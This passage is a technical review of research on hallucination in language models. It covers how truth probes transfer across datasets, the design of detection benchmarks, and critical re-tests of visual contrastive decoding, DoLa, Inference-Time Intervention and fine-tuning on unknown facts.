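Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, worked reasonably well on one another's questions. Those for biology questions and arithmetic problems mostly didn't transfer. They also measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.7 between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes but below 0.5 for most pairs.

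They call such directions nearly orthogonal, which is too strong for the upper part of that range. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.02. Similarity also explained just 35% of the variation in how much performance dropped on a new dataset, so the drops are better evidence than the angles.

More varied training data didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. A more complex detector, which chooses among 16 small networks, did no better than a simple probe.

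This matters in practice when a system lets an answer through only if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. When the aim was to let through at most 30% of wrong answers, the default threshold let through 34% on average on an unfamiliar dataset, and 69% or more in a fifth of the tests. A more cautious method of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the system then let through only 24% of correct answers.

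Dubanowska and colleagues found even weaker transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions. The five detectors they tried scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD after being trained or tuned on all of RAGTruth's tasks. ReDeEP has no probe to train, but the settings that researchers tune on labelled data didn't transfer well either. On a small dataset called Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

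Some detectors have worked on data unlike what they were trained on. In their review of earlier work, Azizian and colleagues describe probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on statements about several subjects and that worked on a new subject. But Levinstein and Herrmann later found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when they made trivial changes such as adding negations. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a varied mixture of tasks to judge its own answers, and it worked fairly well on a dataset left out of training.

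### Shared and specific truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that failed transfer shows only that training on one dataset didn't find a shared truth direction, not that none exists. It proposes that a model has many kinds of truth directions, from general ones to ones that work in a single domain.

One study tested Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Gemini generated four of the five sets, so a shared style may have helped, but the ethical statements came from another source and probes trained on the other sets worked on them too.

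The same probes mostly failed on two datasets about lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains answers that the model changed to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly should fail on that second dataset, so failure there is weak evidence about how well a probe detects hallucinations. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

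They also found a better way to compare directions. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension alike, although activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by this variation:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. For example, two activations might vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. If one probe has weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes differ only in their weight on the second activation, which barely changes, so they rank most answers in a similar order.

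The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained for that kind of data and is nearly perfect on it, so any probe that gives similar scores must also do well. The measure helps explain why directions that look unrelated can transfer, but it can't predict performance on a new dataset without labels.

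These results are compatible with those of Azizian and colleagues. They could both hold if the activations for every dataset contain a weak signal of truth that all datasets share and a strong signal specific to that dataset. A probe trained on one dataset would then rely mainly on the strong signal, which is useless on other datasets. Training on many datasets would make the probe more likely to use the shared signal.

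The experiments with mixed training data also agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it performed almost as well as seven separate probes. Performance dropped when they left the test dataset out of training. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues also came close to separate probes, but they report its success only on domains included in its training data. One probe can therefore work on several datasets it was trained on, but this doesn't show that it will work on a new one.

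It is also unclear whether a joint probe finds one shared signal or combines several specific ones. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, which suggests that the joint probe combines specific signals. Ying and colleagues found that steering along domain-specific directions made Llama more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. A general direction may help detect hallucinations even if the model doesn't use it when answering.

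### Criteria for a detection benchmark

With so many ways for a detector to look better than it is, the choice of benchmark needs explicit standards. Chen and colleagues propose seven:

- errors that models made naturally, not on request
- test labels that people have verified
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions
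- responses from several models
- several subject areas

Trivia+ was designed to meet seven criteria because none of the 23 existing benchmarks reviewed meets all of them. It has 3,224 responses from three models.

Their experiments show why the first criterion matters. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector on each of three datasets. Its F1 score was 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering part and 0.663 on Trivia+. These scores aren't strictly comparable because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. Flagging every answer would score 0.67 on HaluEval, where half the answers are hallucinated, but only 0.52 on Trivia+, where 35% are. However, accuracy shows the same contrast, at 99.6% on HaluEval and 72.7% on Trivia+, where flagging no answers would achieve about 65%.

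Long source texts made detection harder. On Trivia+, the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.725 for source texts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000. An LLM judge's F1 fell less, from 0.712 to 0.621.

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when an LLM labels the test data. The judge's labels were right on only 74.9% of Trivia+. When those labels replaced the human ones, a version of the same judge with three worked examples in its prompt seemed to improve from an F1 of 0.692 to 0.929, because repeating the first judge's mistakes now counted as correct. Mistakes in the training labels had a smaller effect, lowering the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

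Trivia+ also has a selection effect. To find more hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, a rule that also favours long correct answers. They found that detectors performed about equally well across different ranges of ROUGE scores, which suggests that the filter didn't favour hallucinations easier to detect.

A benchmark that meets the criteria can still allow shortcuts. In their comparison, RAGTruth lacks only realistic training labels, yet a rule that uses nothing but the task can match published detectors on it. The variety of tasks makes this shortcut possible, because hallucination rates differ between tasks and a detector can exploit the difference. To address this, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule and a simple linear probe, and tuning it on one dataset before testing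 it on another.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks shape detector scores, write the score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* as

S(d; B) = E[μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)]

The detector *d* receives an input *x*, an answer *y* and some evidence *E*, such as a source text. Π converts its output to the form that the benchmark requires, for example by applying a threshold. The metric μ compares the result with the label ℓ, and E[…] is the average over the benchmark's items. Everything except *d* depends at least partly on the benchmark, so two scores are directly comparable only if the items, labels, conversion and metric are similar enough. SAPLMA's scores of 0.91 on HaluBench and 0.46 on RAGTruth can therefore both be correct without either being its general accuracy.

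Belikova and Rykov classify benchmarks by the origin of the errors, the types of error the labels distinguish, and whether the labels apply to whole responses, individual claims or passages. They add a semi-natural category, between natural and synthetic, for errors that a model made under conditions researchers chose to make errors more likely. Trivia+ arguably belongs in this category because of its ROUGE filter, although Chen and colleagues count its errors as natural.

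They demonstrate the effect of the metric with 154 model outputs in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. They score each person's marks against everyone else's, as if the person were a detector.

| Metric | Reference: passages most others marked | Reference: passages anyone else marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (F1) | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Share of characters in common (F1) | 0.653 | 0.568 |
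| Marks contained in the reference (F1) | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Switching to the broader reference lowers the first two scores and raises the third, although the marks are the same. The researchers proposed the third metric themselves, and they acknowledge that marking a single character in every hallucinated passage earns a perfect score on it.

The formula organises results but doesn't estimate how much each choice matters. Belikova and Rykov didn't run detectors across the benchmarks they classify, so they can't tell how much of the gap between HaluBench and RAGTruth comes from the origin of the errors and how much from the tasks or labels. They ask researchers to state when a detector reads the activations of a model other than the one that wrote the answer, since this changes the signal being tested. In PARALLAX, this applies to RAGTruth. It also applies to HaluBench, because Ravi and colleagues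 took all of its answers from existing datasets or GPT-4o.

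## Decoding and steering methods whose gains depend on the benchmark

Contrastive decoding and steering change what a model writes. This can raise its benchmark score by reducing hallucination or through a simple side effect, such as making the model say "yes" more often. One way to tell which is to compare the method with a sham method that has the same side effect but no plausible connection with hallucination.

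### Visual contrastive decoding on POPE

On POPE, a model hallucinates when it answers "yes" about an object that isn't in the image. Leng and colleagues proposed visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in 2024 to prevent this. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) explain the reasoning behind it in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. A model that associates dining tables with chairs may report chairs in an image of a table even if there are none. Adding noise to the image should make the model rely more on such associations, so answers that become more likely with the noisy image are suspect.

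Before choosing a word, the model gives each candidate a logit, a score that a function called softmax converts into a probability. VCD calculates the logits once with the original image and once with the noisy one, then combines them:

new logit = (1 + α) × original logit − α × noisy logit

The number α sets the strength of the contrast. The subtraction could promote absurd words only because the noisy image makes them even less likely. VCD therefore adds a plausibility constraint that rules out any word whose original probability is less than β times that of the most probable word.

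Yin and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. The table covers two parts of POPE. One pairs COCO photographs with randomly chosen absent objects, and the other pairs GQA photographs with "adversarial" absent objects, which often appear alongside something that is in the picture.

| Part of POPE | VCD | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" per 1,000 present objects | "Yes" per 1,000 absent objects |
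|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | No | 87.1% | 39.2% | 763 | 21 |
| COCO, random | Yes | 88.6% | 46.4% | 850 | 78 |
| GQA, adversarial | No | 80.9% | 54.0% | 849 | 231 |
| GQA, adversarial | Yes | 78.0% | 63.3% | 913 | 353 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. If the model answers "yes" for a share *h* of the present objects and a share *f* of the absent ones, its accuracy is (*h* + 1 − *f*)/2 and its share of "yes" answers is (*h* + *f*)/2. Solving these equations gives *h* = accuracy + yes share − 0.5 and *f* = yes share − accuracy + 0.5.

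On the COCO images, VCD made the model recognise 87 more of every 1,000 present objects and hallucinate 57 more of every 1,000 absent ones. Accuracy rose because the new correct answers outnumbered the new errors, even though the number of hallucinated objects nearly quadrupled. On the GQA images, the model recognised 64 more present objects but hallucinated 122 more absent ones, so accuracy fell.

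### Where the push towards "yes" comes from

For a yes-or-no question, only the gap between the two logits matters. If *d* is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", VCD changes it to

d_new = d + α(d_original − d_noisy)

where *d* on the right is also the gap for the original image. Noise hides objects, so it usually makes "yes" less likely and *d*_noisy smaller than *d*_original. The term in brackets is then positive, and VCD pushes the answer towards "yes". For example, a gap of −0.4 gives "yes" a probability of 40%. If the noisy image lowers the gap to −1.2 and α is 1, the new gap is −0.4 + 0.8, or 0.4, and the probability of "yes" rises to 60%. The answer changes from "no" to "yes" whether or not the object is there.

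When Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA only the noisy COCO images, its share of "yes" answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. The reported accuracy implies that it hallucinated 15 of every 1,000 absent objects, compared with 21 for the original images. The noise made the model miss more objects and invent fewer, whereas VCD assumes that noise makes models invent more.

Yin and colleagues' own results with greedy decoding don't support their argument that VCD does well on POPE overall because models say "no" too often on most parts of it. VCD lowered the accuracy of both LLaVA models they tested, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on seven of the nine combinations of image collection and type of absent object. Accuracy also doesn't always rise when the answers become more balanced. With random absent objects and images from the A-OKVQA collection, VCD raised the smaller model's share of "yes" answers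 from 45.1% to 52.0%, slightly closer to half, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. The effect on accuracy depends on whether most of the answers that change to "yes" concern objects that are present.

### Sham methods and captions

Yin and colleagues then built two methods that push the model towards answering "yes" without comparing images. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows accuracy on COCO images with absent objects chosen at random.

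| Method | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | Qwen-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Added prompt | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

On COCO, changing close calls to "yes" beat VCD for all three models and all three types of absent object. On the other two image collections, where LLaVA was already more likely to answer "yes", this change usually did worse than VCD.

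The sham results show that a gain on POPE's COCO questions isn't evidence of fewer hallucinations. VCD may still have some real benefit, but captioning tests, where a bias towards "yes" can't affect the score, make this less likely. On CHAIR, a captioning measure unrelated to Sun's method of the same name, VCD raised the share of captions that mention an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent from 7.2% to 8.1%. VCD also lowered LLaVA's score on NoCaps, another captioning test, from 83.8 to 81.2.

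### From sampling to greedy decoding

Many papers on contrastive decoding use sampling, in which the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. This puts the baseline at a disadvantage on yes-or-no questions. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a cell phone that isn't in the image. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. If β is 0.1, the plausibility constraint rules out any word with a probability below 9.12% (0.1 × 91.2%). This excludes "yes" and eliminates the random errors without using the noisy image.

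Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint reduces sampling to greedy decoding and accounts for nearly all of VCD's gains. Both claims are somewhat too strong. With two possible answers and a β of 0.1, the constraint removes the less likely answer only if its probability is below 1/11, or about 9%. Otherwise, sampling is unchanged. For LLaVA-7B on COCO with random absent objects, accuracy was 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with the constraint added and 87.1% with greedy decoding, so the constraint closed about half of the gap. On GQA, averaged over three models and three types of absent object, VCD gained 2.0 points over sampling, while the constraint alone gained 1.4.

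Part of the remaining gain may come from the contrast making answers more certain. If the logit for "yes" is higher than the logit for "no" by 2 with the original image and by 1 with the noisy one, VCD with an α of 1 increases the gap to 3. The probability of "yes" rises from 88% to 95%, so sampling picks "no" less often.

A stronger objection to VCD's gains over sampling is that LLaVA-7B was more accurate with greedy decoding, which uses no contrast, than with sampled VCD on seven of POPE's nine parts and equally accurate on an eighth.

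### Newer versions of VCD and corrected labels

Researchers continue to report gains from variants of VCD. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) replaces the noisy image with one that has its most eye-catching regions masked, by default 80% of the image. The push towards "yes" doesn't seem to explain the gains. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that LLaVA-7B answered "yes" about as often with the method as without it.

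Greedy decoding could still explain these gains. Chen and colleagues compare their method with two other contrastive methods and with regular decoding, which they define as sampling, but not with greedy decoding. The next table compares their results for LLaVA-7B with the sampled and greedy results of Yin and colleagues for the same model. The results of Yin and colleagues are averaged over the three image collections, and those of Chen and colleagues appear to be as well.

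| Absent objects | Chen and colleagues: regular → masked contrast | Yin and colleagues: sampling → greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% → 89.5% (+4.8) | 84.0% → 88.4% (+4.4) |
| Popular | 80.8% → 85.7% (+4.9) | 80.0% → 85.0% (+5.0) |
| Adversarial | 77.4% → 81.9% (+4.5) | 76.7% → 81.1% (+4.4) |

The gains are almost the same size, so the masked image seems to account for little of the improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because Chen and colleagues used different labels for the COCO images.

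Those labels come from RePOPE, a 2025 revision by Neuhaus and Hein that corrects wrong labels and removes ambiguous questions. Label errors matter most when the model makes few errors. When asked about randomly chosen objects labelled as absent from COCO images, LLaVA said "yes" to only 21 in every 1,000. If 10 of those 21 objects were visible, only 11 of the answers would be hallucinations, and a method that recognised more such objects would have its correct answers marked wrong. Corrected labels make the counts more reliable, but we still can't tell from them whether a gain comes from answering "yes" more often or from replacing sampling.

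VCD can also make a model say "yes" less often. Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, also tested it with LLaVA-7B and random absent objects in COCO. The share of present objects that the model recognised fell from 72.6% to 67.9%, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.3%. In the equivalent sampled test by Yin and colleagues, the share of present objects recognised rose from about 73% to 84%. The baselines are nearly identical, so the difference probably lies in how the two teams ran VCD, perhaps in the amount of noise. In both tests, accuracy rose or fell with the share of present objects recognised, as expected for a model that says "yes" too rarely.

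Tong and colleagues' own method, LayerCD, replaces the noisy image with crude visual features from an early layer of the part of the model that processes images. It raised the share of present objects recognised to 74.3% and, judging by the reported precision, reduced "yes" answers about absent objects from 6.1% to 2.8%. Simply making a model more or less inclined to say "yes" can't improve both figures, but greedy decoding can, and Yin and colleagues' results with plain greedy decoding were 76.3% and 2.1% on the same questions. Tong and colleagues compared LayerCD only with regular decoding and VCD, both of which used sampling. LayerCD gained more on two other models, including 13 points on Cambrian, so a greedy baseline for those models would be particularly useful.

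### DoLa and its re-test

DoLa, a method by Chuang and colleagues, applies contrastive decoding to text by comparing two layers of the same model. Researchers can convert the activations of an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. DoLa rests on the hypothesis that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so a word that gains probability between an early layer and the final one is more likely to be factual. The score for a word *w* is

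F(w) = log(q_final(w) / q_early(w))

where q_final and q_early are the word's probabilities at the two layers. From a chosen range of layers, DoLa takes the one whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. Like VCD, it has a plausibility constraint that excludes improbable words.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. The early layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.45 and Canberra 0.10, and the final layer gives them 0.50 and 0.40. The model would normally answer Sydney. But Sydney's probability has grown by a factor of only 1.1, while Canberra's has grown by a factor of 4. If these are the only two candidates, DoLa gives Canberra a probability of 4 / (4 + 1.1), or 78%.

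Chuang and colleagues reported DoLa results only for first-generation Llama models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, DoLa raised the TruthfulQA score MC2, the share of total probability given to the true answers, from 0.41 to 0.64. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on ten models. It also used FACTOR, which tests whether a model gives the correct continuation of a news text a higher probability than several incorrect ones.

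| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
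| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

With DoLa, only Llama 1 and Pythia improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and only Llama 1 improved clearly on FACTOR. The comparison favors DoLa, because Da Silva and colleagues tried several settings for each model and reported the one with the best MC1 score on TruthfulQA or the best accuracy on FACTOR. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain, because a more detailed table in the same paper has different baselines for three models and shows Qwen 2 7B gaining slightly on both TruthfulQA scores.

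### Scoring code, models and datasets

About half of Llama 1's original MC2 gain came from the scoring code. Researchers normally score an answer by adding up the logarithms of its words' probabilities, which favours short answers. Chuang and colleagues added up the values of *F* without first converting them to probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues found that these values were all positive, so each extra word raised the total. If *F* averaged 0.5 per word, a 12-word answer would score 6 and a 4-word answer 2. Favouring longer answers helped on TruthfulQA questions where the longest answer is correct. Converting the values to probabilities reduced the MC2 gain from 0.23 to 0.11.

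To confirm the effect of length, Da Silva and colleagues made a sham version of DoLa that did not contrast layers. They took the final layer's logits, made them positive, added 20 to each and summed them over the answer. With this version, Llama 1 scored 0.32 on MC1 and 0.62 on MC2, close to the published 0.32 and 0.64. The sham version raised MC2 for all ten models, reaching 0.68 for Qwen 2 72B.

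Incorrect normalization might also explain why DoLa raised MC2 but lowered MC1 in Sun's test of Llama-3-8B. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa didn't change that model's MC2 when scores were normalized, but raised it from 0.49 to 0.63 when they weren't. However, the two teams' baselines differ, so their procedures must differ in other ways too.

On FACTOR, Llama 1 reached 62% with the original scoring and 63% with normalized probabilities, compared with a baseline of 58%, so the scoring code doesn't explain the gain. The choice of model matters more here, since none of the other nine models gained more than about a point.

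Da Silva and colleagues offer an explanation for the models that didn't improve. They tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers across layers and found that both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. An early layer therefore contains little information about which answer is correct, so subtracting it can't help much. In OLMo, this pattern had appeared by 100 billion training tokens.

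Even for Llama 1, the best settings depend on the dataset. DoLa did best on TruthfulQA when it chose the early layer from the upper half of the model, and on FACTOR when it chose from the lower half. Choosing from the upper half reduced accuracy on FACTOR from 58.5% to 53.7%. The plausibility constraint also had opposite effects on the two datasets. On TruthfulQA, with the cutoff of 0.1 that Chuang and colleagues used, normalized MC1 was 0.255, below the baseline of 0.257, and the gain appeared only after Da Silva and colleagues removed the constraint. On FACTOR, removing it eliminated nearly all of the gain. A developer who tuned DoLa on one of these datasets could easily choose settings that don't work on the other.

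Both tests score prewritten text, so they don't show what DoLa does to answers a model writes itself. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Llama-3-8B on two sets of questions with documents that contradict the model's memory. With DoLa, the share of answers that matched the document went from 42.7% to 44.3% on one set and from 69.4% to 68.5% on the other. Both changes are well within the reported variation.

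### Inference-Time Intervention

Steering methods often learn from the same benchmark that researchers use to test them. In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced a method of this kind, known as ITI. It acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and has four steps:

1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with each of its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Have the model read each pair and record the activations of every head at the last token.
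2. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and select the heads with the most accurate probes. For LLaMA-7B, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time.
3. For each selected head, find the direction θ from the average activations for false answers to the average for true ones.
4. While the model writes, shift the output of each selected head in that direction at every token.

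The shift is

new output = old output + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength. With an α of 15 and a σ of 0.2, the output moves 3 units along θ. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and an α of 15 after trying different values on TruthfulQA questions.

"Inference-Time Intervention" evaluates ITI by two-fold cross-validation, learning the directions from half the questions, testing on the other half, and then swapping the halves. The share of truthful answers from LLaMA-7B rose from 31.6% to 45.1%. A shift in a random direction left the share almost unchanged, at 32.3%, so the learned direction matters. Accuracy on the multiple-choice form rose less, from 25.7% to 28.8%.

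Cross-validation tests the directions on new questions, but the answers still share TruthfulQA's style, so the directions could partly represent cues such as the negations in its true answers.

Some of the increase in truthfulness also comes from answers that say less. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more such replies. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports truthfulness and informativeness separately for Llama-2-7B-chat. ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 94.5% but lowered the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 80.6%. These figures imply that the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 66–67% to between 75% and 81%. That is a gain of 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with 28 for truthfulness alone.

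The choice of judge also affects these figures. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade Llama-2-7B-chat's answers, and it rated only 5.3% of the unsteered ones informative, whereas the judge used by Cheng and colleagues rated 99.5% informative. Differences in the prompts or answers may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. Both teams found that ITI made the model more truthful.

### Transfer to other questions and models

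Li and colleagues took the directions and settings from TruthfulQA and tested them unchanged on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the model had to give the true answer a higher probability. MMLU already has its own answer options.

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
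| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

The improvements show that the directions are also useful outside TruthfulQA. But on Natural Questions, where guessing between two answers would score 50%, ITI only moved the model from slightly below that score to slightly above it.

Cheng and colleagues found similar transfer with Llama-2-7B-chat. With directions from TruthfulQA, ITI raised MC2 from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA. Their own method, which reached 59.3% and 67.6% respectively, uses the probes to check each word as the model writes. When an answer seems to be going wrong, the method goes back ten tokens and steers from there, with a strength based on the probes' scores. They conclude that the directions represent general features of truth. But they followed the format of Li and colleagues, so their test doesn't show whether the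 model would write more correct answers, or whether the directions partly reflect a difference in style between real answers and false ones that a language model made up.

There is also some evidence of transfer to questions without answer options. Zhan and colleagues selected heads on TruthfulQA with their own method, then reused them on two reasoning datasets, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. They report clearly higher exact-match scores than with the unsteered model, and better results than with ITI. However, this supports their selection method more than the original one.

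Transfer between models seems less reliable than transfer between question sets. Zhan and colleagues learned new directions for each model, but ITI improved some models and harmed others on TruthfulQA itself:

| Model | MC1 without steering | MC1 with ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 32.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 28.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% |
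| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% |

They suggest that the newer models' attention heads, which share some of their computations, may be the cause. But Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B imply that ITI raised its MC1 by about 1 point, whereas Zhan and colleagues found a 9-point fall. The settings probably matter as well. When Zhan and colleagues varied the steering strength in a separate test, ITI raised Llama-2-7B-chat's score from 28.5% without steering to 35.2% at a strength of 10, but lowered it to 23.5% at 25.

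A new method can also look better when the baseline it is compared with makes the model worse. Zhan and colleagues report that their method improves on ITI by up to 81.5%. That figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI had cut MC1 from 40.2% to 24.5%. Their method reached 44.4%, only about 4 points above the unmodified model.

### Directions that detect errors without correcting them

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that detects hallucinations can also correct them. They ran seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) on 500 TriviaQA questions and trained probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. They then steered along the direction between the average activations for right and wrong answers, using six strengths for each model, three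 of them in the reverse direction. Steering did not turn any wrong answers into right ones in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

This suggests that a probe can detect a sign of error that does not contribute to the error. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have steered in the wrong way. Their intervention was much weaker than ITI. They changed one layer at one position, just before the answer began, by up to 3 standard deviations, whereas ITI changes 48 heads at every token with a strength of 15. Steering corrected none of the models' roughly 2,400 wrong answers. Even random changes should occasionally correct one, so the steering may have hardly affected the answers.

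The questions also differ in what a correct answer requires. A model can often improve on TruthfulQA just by denying a myth or declining to comment, so a general shift towards caution or denial could raise its score. A TriviaQA question requires a specific name, and no shift can supply a name that the model never learned. The smallest model, GPT-2 Small, answered only 13% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so it probably didn't know most of the answers. Missing knowledge explains less for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 64% right and should have known some of the answers it missed.

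ITI's gains on TriviaQA don't contradict this result, because both Li and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues had models choose between given answers. Steering can make a true answer probable enough to beat one false alternative but not probable enough for the model to write it. Applying ITI at full strength to TriviaQA and having the model write its own answers would test this directly. The test should count the right answers that steering makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it corrects, as Yin and colleagues also recommend for contrastive decoding.

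## What fine-tuning data do to factual accuracy

Fine-tuning can supply a name that a model never learned, which steering can't do. But training a model to give answers it doesn't know may also teach it to guess. Suppose a developer trains a model to reply "Hubbard County" when someone asks where Benedict is located. If the model already links the two places, this trains it to answer from memory. Otherwise, it trains the model to produce a plausible answer without the knowledge to support it, and the model may then do the same with other questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several other researchers had suggested this explanation by 2023.

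### Sorting questions by what the model knows

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using EntityQuestions, a dataset of short factual questions generated from the Wikidata database.

To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded one greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

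| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? |

About a third of the questions were labeled Unknown. Some of these labels are probably wrong, because Gekhman and colleagues graded answers by exact match. Of 100 rejected answers that they checked, ten were paraphrases of the reference answer or differed from it only in how specific they were.

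They then built training sets of 6,142 examples each, with different shares of Unknown questions, and trained the model on each set for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so a fine-tuned model could answer them only from what it knew before fine-tuning. A lower score meant that it had become worse at using that knowledge.

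Hallucination here has the narrow meaning of a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether the model guesses more often about facts it never learned, because plain accuracy scores a wrong guess and a refusal the same.

### Early stopping and filtering

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. When half the training set was Unknown, test accuracy was highest after the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at about that point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

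Gekhman and colleagues also tested removing the Unknown examples. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs it clearly improved accuracy, and the improvement was larger when the original set had contained more Unknown examples.

A filter can also be too strict. The next table compares training sets of equal size, each drawn from one category or from the natural mixture.

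| Training examples | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
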